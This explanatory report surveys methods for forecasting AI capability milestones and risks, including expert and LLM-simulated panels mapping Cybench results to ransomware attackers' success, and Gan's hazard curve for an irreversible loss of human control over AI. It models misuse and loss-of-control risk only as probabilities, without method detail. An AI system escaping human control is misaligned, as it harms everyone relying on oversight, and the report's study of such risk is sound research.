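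It is also impossible to tell from the spending alone whether a boom has already happened or companies only expect one. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another boom next year raises the amount of equipment a company wants by 78% before that boom happens. The same spending would therefore be consistent with a past boom of only about 1.9-fold if companies also saw a 50% yearly chance of another boom of that size. Wachter and Wachter get 2.69 by assuming that companies expected almost no further booms before 2028, an assumption they call unrealistic but transparent.

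Wachter and Wachter give 2029 and 2030 each a 50% chance of another boom. That means a 25% chance of no further boom, in which case AI adds 5% to GDP, a 50% chance of one boom, which raises the gain to 20%, and a 25% chance of two, which raises it to 58%. They chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability, and they point to wide disagreement among forecasters of AGI. They did not derive the figure from the investment data.

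But a forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of a boom will get different probabilities from one who is sure it is 50%. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and is the same in both years. Each year still has a 50% chance of a boom, but the chance of no boom rises to 41%, the chance of exactly one falls to 18%, and the chance of two rises to 41%. The extremes become much more likely, although the average number of booms is the same.

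After 2030, the yearly chance of a boom falls to 4%, which Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has a dividend yield of about 1%, so if investors require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute this growth to booms that each raise productivity by 169%, so the yearly chance is 0.07/1.69, or about 4%.

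As in Chen's model, prices determine only a combination of a boom's probability and size. The same 7% growth could come from twofold booms with a 7% yearly chance or fivefold booms with a 1.75% yearly chance. The estimated chance also depends on the return investors require, which nobody observes directly. If they required 7% instead of 8%, the estimate would fall from about 4% to 3.5%.

Li and colleagues' values give a 55% chance of a tenfold jump in AI capability in the first year, and Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a boom that raises an industry's productivity 2.7-fold. The two probabilities are close by coincidence, since they refer to different events, and neither comes from a count of how often such events happen.

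### How often jumps have happened

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its study of discontinuous progress measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the frequency of jumps in their collection is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

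Their measure also depends on how fast a technology was already improving. In Li and colleagues' model, capability initially doubles every 4.5 months, so a tenfold jump equals only 15 months of progress at that rate. In a field that improves by 2% a year, the same jump would equal more than a century of progress. Historical frequencies of "a century of progress at once" are therefore weak evidence about the chance of a tenfold jump in AI.

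Researchers have also tested AI indices for acceleration, a different kind of change in which the index keeps rising smoothly but more steeply than before. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, fitted the capability scores of the best models with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which they estimated from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was more than twice as steep as the first.

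They first tried this on simulated data. With moderate noise, and if all models sped up together, the test detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the test never misses a real acceleration, a positive result raises that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

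On the real data, the breakpoint came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before then and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of two. That threshold is arbitrary, so narrowly missing it shouldn't count as a failure to find acceleration. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a better test. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures of AI capability. To guard against overfitting, they compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fitting. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models.

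The four measures largely capture the same advance, so they don't count as four independent cases. The result also doesn't show the feedback that Li and colleagues assume, in which every improvement speeds up the next, because a one-time switch to faster growth would look the same. This is also true of METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues' breakpoint falls several months before the first reasoning models appeared, which suggests that the test can't date a change precisely.

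Even if the acceleration of 2024 was a random event of a kind that will happen again, one event in about three years of data is too few to estimate the rate with any precision. A standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.008 to 1.9 events a year, so the chance of another within a year could be between 0.8% and 84%. Chen's highest value of 1% and Wachter and Wachter's 50% are both within that range, although their events are of a different kind.

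A second acceleration may already have happened. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that the pace of AI research progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR also cautioned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Counting this as a second event in four years would raise the lower end of the range to about 6% and leave the upper end at 84%.

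## Curves set by expert judgement

When an event has few or no past cases, some researchers choose the curve themselves or ask other people for it. The index may still be a measurement, such as a benchmark result, but each probability on the curve is somebody's estimate.

### From benchmark exercises to an attacker's chance of success

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help a criminal group attack a large company. The paper's model of the attack has six parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, three steps that must succeed, and the damage. The experts estimated only one of the three steps, the creation and use of malicious software. Forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step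 without a language model.

The index came from Cybench, the set of cybersecurity exercises that Pimpale and colleagues also used. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each exercise, which gives a measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five exercises that had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts estimated the criminal group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the language model could solve. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and revised it, all within 15 minutes.

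Nine experts took part, and seven answered all five questions. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts for misreading the question, so the estimates for the three harder exercises come from only five people. The table averages the revised estimates.

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise solved | Experts | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 28% | 27% | 28% |
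| 42 minutes | 7 | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 5 | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 5 | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 5 | 72% | 38% | 58% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. They filled in the curve between the five exercises using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many possible curves and favours those that best fit the estimates, giving less weight to points on which the experts disagreed. They intend the curve to show the trend and warn against reading exact probabilities from it.

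No expert gave an answer close to the 58% average in the last row. The three experts in group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in group B gave 38%. A standard 95% interval for the mean of these five answers runs from 35% to 81%. That interval is too narrow, because the members of each group had heard one another's arguments, so the five answers are more like two independent ones.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that exercises test isolated problems, whereas a real attack involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Another Cybench result would not resolve this disagreement, because the groups disagreed about what such results mean.

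Some of the spread came from the question's unclear wording. Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise reliably or only once. Some also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

The result is a success rate for people using AI, not a threshold distribution, so the curve starts at 25% and need not reach 100%. Expected damage is proportional to this rate, so if the other five parts of the attack model stay the same, going from 25% to 58% multiplies the expected damage by 2.3. The multiplier is 2.9 using group A's average and 1.5 using group B's.

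A curve set by expert judgement can have as few as two points. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if language models reached several stated capabilities. These two points show a fivefold rise in estimated risk, but not where between them the increase occurs.

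### A language model in place of the panel

Expert panels are slow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger procedure, in which a risk model can have tens of quantities, most of which need an estimate at five levels of AI capability. Each risk model takes experts up to a month of part-time work. The procedure also makes the question more precise. An AI model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and experts give a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess.

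To save time, the researchers also put the questions to a language model. It first analyses the benchmark task and lists what else an AI that can solve it could do. It then sets a plausible range for the probability, checks its answer for over- and underconfidence, and compares it with what happens in practice. Another language model wrote backgrounds and habits of mind for five invented cybersecurity experts, and the researchers repeat the process with each expert and average the results.

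The researchers checked the method in four ways. The language model could judge from descriptions which Cybench exercises had taken people longer. Its estimates of the attacker's chance of success rose with the difficulty of the exercise. The estimates also moved in a sensible direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences. They followed the trend and the reasoning of one of the two human groups.

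The first three checks concern only the order and direction of the estimates, so an estimator could pass them with probabilities that are all far too high or too low. The fourth involves the size of the estimates, but the two human groups ended at 38% and 72%, so an estimator can't agree closely with both.

A further test compared estimates based on Cybench with estimates based on BountyBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, for AI models with known results on both. The estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This is small compared with the gap between the human groups, but it is a large part of the 5 to 10 point advantage that the workshop's experts thought existing models gave attackers.

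The language model and human experts disagreed much more about total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a ransomware scenario, people expected far larger increases than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The language model inferred less from success on exercises, in line with group B's argument. Small disagreements grow quickly when a risk model multiplies its factors. If people estimate each of nine factors 30% higher than the language model does, their total is more than ten times as high.

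Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of five simulated experts on quantities with known answers. They showed each panel how often various AI agents succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark, withheld one agent's result and asked the panel to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the average error on each of three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

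This is good evidence that language models can estimate how capable other AI models are. It is weaker evidence about attacks, since a benchmark score is several steps away from a successful crime. On one benchmark, the panels erred most when the withheld agent was better than every agent they had seen, which put them in the same position as anyone forecasting the next model. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

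Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies, including the Cybench workshop, and found agreement on most quantities. In the ransomware scenario, they traced a persistent gap between people and simulated experts to an ambiguous question. When they reworded it and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. Repeating a question takes almost no effort with a simulated panel, whereas a human panel would have to meet again. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants at a workshop on risk modelling still considered human specialists the most valid source, but saw language models as a possible supplement or replacement because specialists are scarce.

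### An exponential hazard for catastrophe

Gan's papers on slowing AI development use a curve without any panel. The event is a catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (F here is a position on the index, whereas earlier it stood for a threshold distribution.) In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard per unit of capability, when companies develop AI at full speed, is

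b × e^(κF).

Adding this up from 0 to F gives the total hazard so far,

H(F) = b × (e^(κF) − 1)/κ.

Gan fixes one of the two constants, κ, by assuming that three quarters of the total hazard comes in the second half of the scale. The second half then has three times the hazard of the first. On an exponential curve, the ratio of the two halves is e^(κ/2), so κ must be 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. This makes the hazard per unit of capability nine times as high at the end of the scale as at the start.

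The other choice is a 75% chance of catastrophe over the whole scale, which corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, and makes b about 0.381. A quarter of that hazard, 0.347, comes in the first half, so the chance of catastrophe by the halfway point is 1 − e^(−0.347), or 29%. If there has been none by then, the chance in the second half is 65%.

In calendar time, the danger is even more concentrated near the end of the scale. At full speed, capability takes 18 months to cover the whole scale, and the first half takes 15 of them. The hazard per month rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, because capability grows 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, and each unit of capability is nine times as dangerous.

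Both choices are assumed rather than measured. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same curve and lists the three-quarters share as an assumption. The 75% total comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project. Gan states that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates" and also runs the scenario with lower totals. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%. The table shows how the chance of catastrophe by the halfway point depends on both choices.

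| Chance of catastrophe over the whole scale | Half of the hazard in the second half | Three quarters (Gan) | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 25% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gan derives other inputs from judgements too. AI Futures Project thought that a regime of outside safety assessments would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard to give 40%. If AI Futures Project had said 50%, the figure would have been 5.8%.

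The curve also can't be used to date a milestone. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI reaches every capability level on a date that the model fixes in advance, and only the catastrophe is uncertain. A forecaster could use the formula for a milestone at an unknown level by treating 1 − e^(−H(F)) as a threshold distribution, but a view about how dangerous AI becomes is no reason to choose this curve for how soon AI can do a job. The distribution is the Gompertz curve, which actuaries use for human death rates. Its hazard rises exponentially, so it eventually rises faster than the hazard of a logistic or normal curve. With Gan's constants, the milestone would have a 25% chance of lying beyond the end of the scale.

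### AGI at 0.50, superintelligence at 0.80

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does model milestones, and places them on the scale by assumption. Capability, x, is 0 today and 1 at the limit of what current research methods can reach. AGI is at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80, values that Burtsev calls illustrative. Progress gets harder near the limit, so without help from AI, capability grows at the rate

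dx/dt = r × (1 − x)².

Solving this gives the time needed to reach level x,

T(x) = x / (r × (1 − x)).

AGI therefore takes 1/r years and superintelligence takes 4/r. Burtsev uses surveys to choose r. In one survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. In another, of 205 experts, the median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives at all. Burtsev sets the date of AGI at 2050, 24 years from 2026, so r is 1/24 per year and superintelligence takes 96 years.

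Burtsev then adds feedback from AI to AI research, with a strength a that nobody has measured.

| Strength of feedback, a | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5 |

The 24 years in the first row restate the survey's answer, because r was chosen to match 2050. They would stay the same if AGI were moved to 0.40 or 0.60 and r were again chosen to match that date. But moving AGI on this invented scale would change the wait for superintelligence by decades, because the survey would then imply a different speed. The wait would be 144 years with AGI at 0.40 and 64 years with AGI at 0.60.

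The lower rows may also count AI's help with research twice. The experts who said 2050 presumably allowed for some of that help, and if they did, treating 2050 as the date without any help makes the dates with feedback too early. Burtsev describes the runs as demonstrations of how feedback works rather than as probabilistic forecasts, and they serve that purpose well. In every run with feedback, the date for superintelligence moves earlier by more years than the date for AGI.

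### Do such curves only restate opinion?

The headline probabilities from these curves repeat the judgements used to fit them. Gan's model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed because Gan fitted it to 75%. One of the papers reports b as 0.380750, but that precision comes from the arithmetic and adds no evidence about AI.

A curve can still extend expert forecasts to scenarios the survey didn't cover. The experts in Burtsev's second survey gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. On the path without feedback, capability reaches 0.35, 0.50 and 0.62 in those years. A threshold distribution with these quartiles reproduces the survey exactly, so it adds no new information about those dates. But if research ran twice as fast from 2026, the same distribution would move the dates to mid-2032, 2038 and mid-2045 without another survey. This update depends on the assumption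 that the experts had Burtsev's baseline speed in mind, which nobody asked them to confirm.

Running a model with several people's numbers shows which of its results depend on opinion. Gan calculates how productive safety research has to be for a regulator to promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Changing the total from 75% to 25%, 10% or 5% doesn't affect this result, because Gan lowers the cap in proportion. Other results do depend on the total. In Gan's model of three racing companies, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule when the total is 75%, but 69% when it is 25%. When the total is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed.

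Nuclear safety provides another argument for writing opinions down as numbers. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, critics attacked a 1975 study of reactor accidents, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the study stated its assumptions explicitly, reviewers could challenge particular data and estimates. The Cybench workshop had a similar benefit on a small scale, showing that the experts disagreed mainly about the relevance of the exercises.

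More detail does not always help. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the modelling team wrote that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. The team's models also assume their quantities are independent, although criminals who find an attack profitable will probably try it more often. Modelling that link would require experts to estimate more numbers.

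A prediction that could fail would answer the objection better than agreement between two methods, since both can be wrong, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. One of their risk models predicts that once language models master BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice. If no rise followed, that would count against the model, but a rise would be harder to interpret because AI and the threat statistics are changing at the same time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues therefore hope to register predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without a language model, where the effect of AI is easier to isolate.

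## How the forms are chosen and tested

Forecasters usually choose a curve because a theory implies it, it is easy to work with, it fits past data, or it looks right to them. They rarely choose one because its earlier predictions came true.

Ord derived his constant hazard from a theory that long tasks are chains of subtasks. A theory can also suggest which scale to use. Cotra's formula for training compute multiplies several uncertain terms, so their logarithms add up, and a sum of many independent unknowns tends towards a bell curve. This is a reason to draw the curve over the logarithm of compute instead of compute itself. The advantage of a theory is that data can show it to be wrong. METR had recorded enough passes and failures for Hamilton to show that Ord's curve falls too fast on long tasks.

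The logistic curve is popular largely because it is convenient. Kwa chose it partly for its simplicity. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons when it looks for acceleration, because progress is then roughly linear. Choosing a form for convenience does little harm where the candidate curves nearly agree, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one curve where they differ.

Past data can settle which form to use if they include enough informative results at the extremes. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of chess ratings. The rating system once used a normal curve to turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. A logistic curve replaced it because its thicker tails better matched how often weak players beat strong ones. Such upsets are rare, but people play enough chess to measure how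 often they happen. AI benchmarks have far fewer informative results at the extremes, and Ho and colleagues could not tell a logistic curve from a straight line cut off at both ends.

Forecasters have to rely heavily on judgement when AI has never reached the milestone. Lifland used judgement to set a 45% chance of shrinking doubling times, and Cotra used it to weight her anchors.

### What an unreached milestone can show

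In the invented example from the first section, the threshold for a milestone has a median of 190. One forecaster uses a logistic curve with a scale of 10, and another uses a normal curve with the same standard deviation.

| Index | Probability that the threshold is at or below this value: logistic | Same, normal | Logistic divided by normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012% | 0.00003% | About 350 |
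| 130 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 160 | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1 |
| 190 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The logistic and normal curves give nearly the same probability at an index of 160, but at 130 one gives five times the probability of the other. They differ by the same factor at the top of the scale, where the logistic curve gives a 0.25% chance that an index of 250 is still not enough and the normal curve gives 0.05%.

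The disagreement between the logistic and normal curves matters most for judging whether a model might already have a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, and less for forecasting the next year. If the milestone has not arrived by the time the index reaches 130, the logistic curve gives a 0.85% chance that it arrives as the index rises to 145, and the normal curve gives 0.61%.

No observation so far can distinguish between the two curves. The logistic curve gives a 95.3% probability that the milestone will not have arrived when the index reaches 160, and the normal curve gives 95.1%. If it has not arrived by then, someone who began with equal confidence in both curves should still have almost exactly equal confidence in them.

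The same problem applies to the median, which changes the date much more. Suppose a third forecaster also uses a logistic curve with a scale of 10, but puts the median at 250. With the index rising 15 points a year, this forecaster expects the milestone four years later than the first. An observer starts with equal confidence in the medians of 190 and 250 and watches the index rise without the milestone arriving. This evidence becomes useful only around the time the earlier forecast falls due. The observer's confidence in the later median is 51% when the index reaches 160, 55% at 175, 67% at 190 and 84% at 205.

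The milestone's arrival would provide a lot of information about the median but little about the shape of the curve, because it would give only one threshold value. If the milestone arrived exactly at 190, that outcome would be about 14% more likely under the logistic curve than under the normal one, so equal confidence in the two would shift to 53% for the logistic and 47% for the normal.

### Stretching the scale

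The shape of a threshold distribution also depends on the units of the index. If 5 ECI points always corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index, a forecaster could plot the logistic curve with a median of 190 ECI points against either measure.

| Index | Time horizon, as a multiple of the horizon at the median | Probability that the threshold is at or below this level |
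|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1/64 | 4.7% |
| 175 | 1/8 | 18% |
| 190 | 1 | 50% |
| 205 | 8 | 82% |
| 220 | 64 | 95% |

Against index points, these probabilities form an S. Against hours they do not: the curve is steepest at the very start and flattens from there on. The first eighth of the distance to the median horizon contains 18% of the probability, and the remaining seven eighths contain 32%. In symbols, if y = g(x) is the new scale and g always rises, the distribution on the new scale is

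G(y) = F(g⁻¹(y)).

Each AI model keeps its probability, and only the spacing between models changes.

Choosing a curve's shape before its scale causes trouble, because the same shape gives different probabilities on different scales. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 5% chance that a one-hour horizon is enough for some milestone and a 50% chance that 64 hours is enough. Both fit a logistic curve through those points, the first over hours and the second over the logarithm of hours. For a horizon of eight hours, the first gets 7% and the second gets 19%. For 512 hours, the first gets practically 100% and the second gets 81%.

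Any threshold distribution that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 becomes exactly logistic if the scale is stretched in one way, and exactly normal if it is stretched in another. Whether the logistic curve is right therefore depends on whether the scale is right, and it isn't obvious what would make a scale right.

### Does capability come in equal units?

Lewis argues that no scale for AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Claims that AI progress is speeding up, or that one release was twice as big a jump as another, need a scale with equal steps. Benchmark scores don't have them, because if a designer includes many problems of similar difficulty, the score jumps when models reach that difficulty.

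The ECI is meant to solve this problem by combining many benchmarks, but the distances between its scores come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes. On that curve, for a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different S-curve would give somewhat different distances. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the benchmark results would determine little more than the order of the models.

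Time horizons have real units, but Lewis doubts that an hour of horizon is a unit of capability. If the horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months always add more hours than all earlier progress combined. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, so measured in hours, this one update was a larger advance than all progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms removes this oddity, but that choice has to be justified.

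Lewis also suspects that benchmarks change along with the models. Developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, around the time researchers began writing many more tests of reasoning, so part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found that year could come from the tests. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the index might still rank and space models correctly even if the newer benchmarks separate them more sharply.

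*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a milder version of the argument. It objects to extending trend lines on benchmarks that mix different kinds of tasks, but objects less to doing so on measures with natural units, including METR's time horizons. It also accepts using benchmarks to track whether a model can do a particular thing yet. That exception covers forecasts whose milestone is a test result, but not forecasts that require guessing what test result full automation of coding requires.

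Epoch AI argues that the ECI is linear in how impressive a gain is, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. This claim is hard to test, and the one comparison available goes against it. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that the data on older models were too sparse.

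To calculate the chance of reaching a milestone, a forecaster only needs an index on which a higher value means a more capable model. The index doesn't need equal units, because stretching its scale leaves each term in the formula unchanged, provided that the forecaster stretches the threshold distribution and the predicted path of the index in the same way.

Forecasters usually get the path by extending a straight line. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also defends this practice, arguing that even if someone has warped the axis to make past progress look straight, the line may stay straight, and asks for a counterexample. This shifts the argument from what the units mean to whether extending the line gives accurate predictions, which people can check. In a comment on Lewis's essay, another reader makes a similar point about engineers, who list the outcomes they need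 and the quantities they can measure, build a model connecting the two, and keep testing it.

A warped scale is good enough while its predictions hold, but the only predictions that have been checked are about the index itself. Nguyen and Fithian note that there is no guarantee that difficulty will keep rising roughly in line with the logarithm of human time on tasks longer than the present limit of about 30 hours. It could rise faster or hardly at all, and the usual logistic fit would not reveal the change. Lewis adds that a forecaster who extrapolates an index to a threshold relies entirely on the threshold to connect the index with real-world effects. Equal units would not help with that connection, because no one has observed it.

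### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

People also disagree about the form of the path. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged METR's claim that time horizons grow exponentially. METR had tried an S-curve and reported that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

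Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons, both of which they acknowledge. First, they measured both errors on the data used for fitting, and the S-curve has an extra adjustable number. Second, they fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises squared errors in its logarithm.

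Whether errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms largely determines which models influence the fit. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 24 seconds instead of four minutes, and misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10%. In minutes, the tenfold error on GPT-4 adds 13 to the sum of squared errors and the small error on GPT-5 adds 188. In logarithms, the GPT-4 error adds 5.3 and the GPT-5 error adds about 0.01. Ge and colleagues' S-curve, fitted in minutes, therefore mostly describes the last few models, while METR's exponential, fitted in logarithms, describes seven years of models.

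Ge and colleagues also offer a theory in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for the reasoning that developers later trained into them. When the effects of several technologies multiply, growth looks exponential until the first technology levels off, slows while the others are still improving, and stops after the last one levels off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, forecasting AI progress means forecasting whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which they leave to people who know the field.

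Later measurements soon went against the simple S-curve. Ge and colleagues do not state its ceiling, but an S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's horizons were around 1.8 hours in June 2025, which implies a ceiling of three and a half to four hours. METR measured horizons above that ceiling for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the early Claude Mythos Preview, and the last was above 16 hours. Part of the difference comes from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about half. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives between five and six hours, near the very bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

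The two-technology model did little better. Its projection stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026, and doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches only about five hours by then. So the measurements also contradicted METR's long-run exponential, which grew too slowly. Growth could still level off, since an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the measurements.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they said that continued exponential growth was plausible. A version for the machine learning conference ICML makes a stronger claim in its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The weaker claim, that the forecasts are fragile, has held up better. The fifteen data points could neither rule out a plateau nor show when one would occur.

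Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people announced too early. It proposes a default for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t/(a + t).

With seven years of scaling since 2019, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. This calculation has the same form as Davidson's beta-geometric curve, with years of continued growth in place of failed trials. It also has the same weakness, because somebody has to choose the start date. The rule as *Astral Codex Ten* states it counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was the acceleration of 2024, the trend was about two years old in 2026, and the chance of another change within two years is about 50%.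 The next change could also be a further acceleration.

### Scoring rules, reliability diagrams and backtests

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. Someone who believes 14% and states q expects a score of

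0.14 × (1 − q)² + 0.86 × q²,

which is lowest when q is 0.14. The logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper as well.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat very small probabilities very differently. Suppose a milestone arrives after one forecaster gave it a probability of 0.25% and another gave it 0.05%. Their Brier scores are 0.995 and 0.999, a difference too small to notice in an average, while their logarithmic scores are 6.0 and 7.6. Even with the logarithmic score, if 0.25% is right, it would take about 1,500 independent milestones with these same two forecasts to build up evidence of 20 to 1 against the second forecaster.

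Nguyen and Fithian compared curves for task success using a family of elementary scores, each of which evaluates a curve at one probability level. At the 80% level, for example, a curve receives a penalty of 0.8 if it gave more than 80% to an attempt that failed, and 0.2 if it gave less than 80% to one that succeeded. Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture of these elementary scores, so a curve that does better at every level does better on any proper score. A Murphy diagram plots the elementary scores for all levels. At the 50% level, the score depends only on the model's 50% horizon, so it directly tests METR's headline number.

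The researchers divided METR's 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the results on the other four. Their flexible curves had better average scores than the logistic baseline on all 12 measures. This advantage appeared only when they pooled the AI models. For most individual models, the difference was too uncertain to tell the curves apart.

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the events happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 14% of the events given a 14% chance will happen. With 100 such forecasts, the observed share would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish the logistic forecaster's 14% from the normal forecaster's 16%. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 1,200 independent forecasts, but AI milestones are not independent,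 because one strong model can reach several at once. A reliability diagram also doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell which events are more likely, since someone who gives every event the average frequency looks perfectly calibrated.

A backtest makes forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then compares them with what happened later. Pimpale and colleagues' backtest showed which method of forecasting benchmark scores from dates had worked best over periods of a few months. Such a test can expose a poor model of the index or a poor conversion from the index to a benchmark score. It can't score a threshold distribution for full automation of coding, because that milestone hasn't yet been reached. The same limit applies to the grading of the AI 2027 scenario.

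### How expert panels have done

If no data can test the curve, the accuracy of past forecasts by the people drawing it might still be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, collected forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14%, and the measured score was 33%. The two figures may be for different sets of problems, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

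Taken at face value, the error represents more or less time depending on the benchmark's slope. On Ho and colleagues' formula, a rise from 14% to 33% takes about six months of progress on a benchmark with a slope of 4, and about 16 months on one with a slope of 1.5. The panel may have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, or it may have expected the right improvement but thought the problems were harder for AI than they were. The error doesn't show which mistake the panel made, and only the second concerns the transform. Asking forecasters to predict the ECI in the same survey could separate the two.

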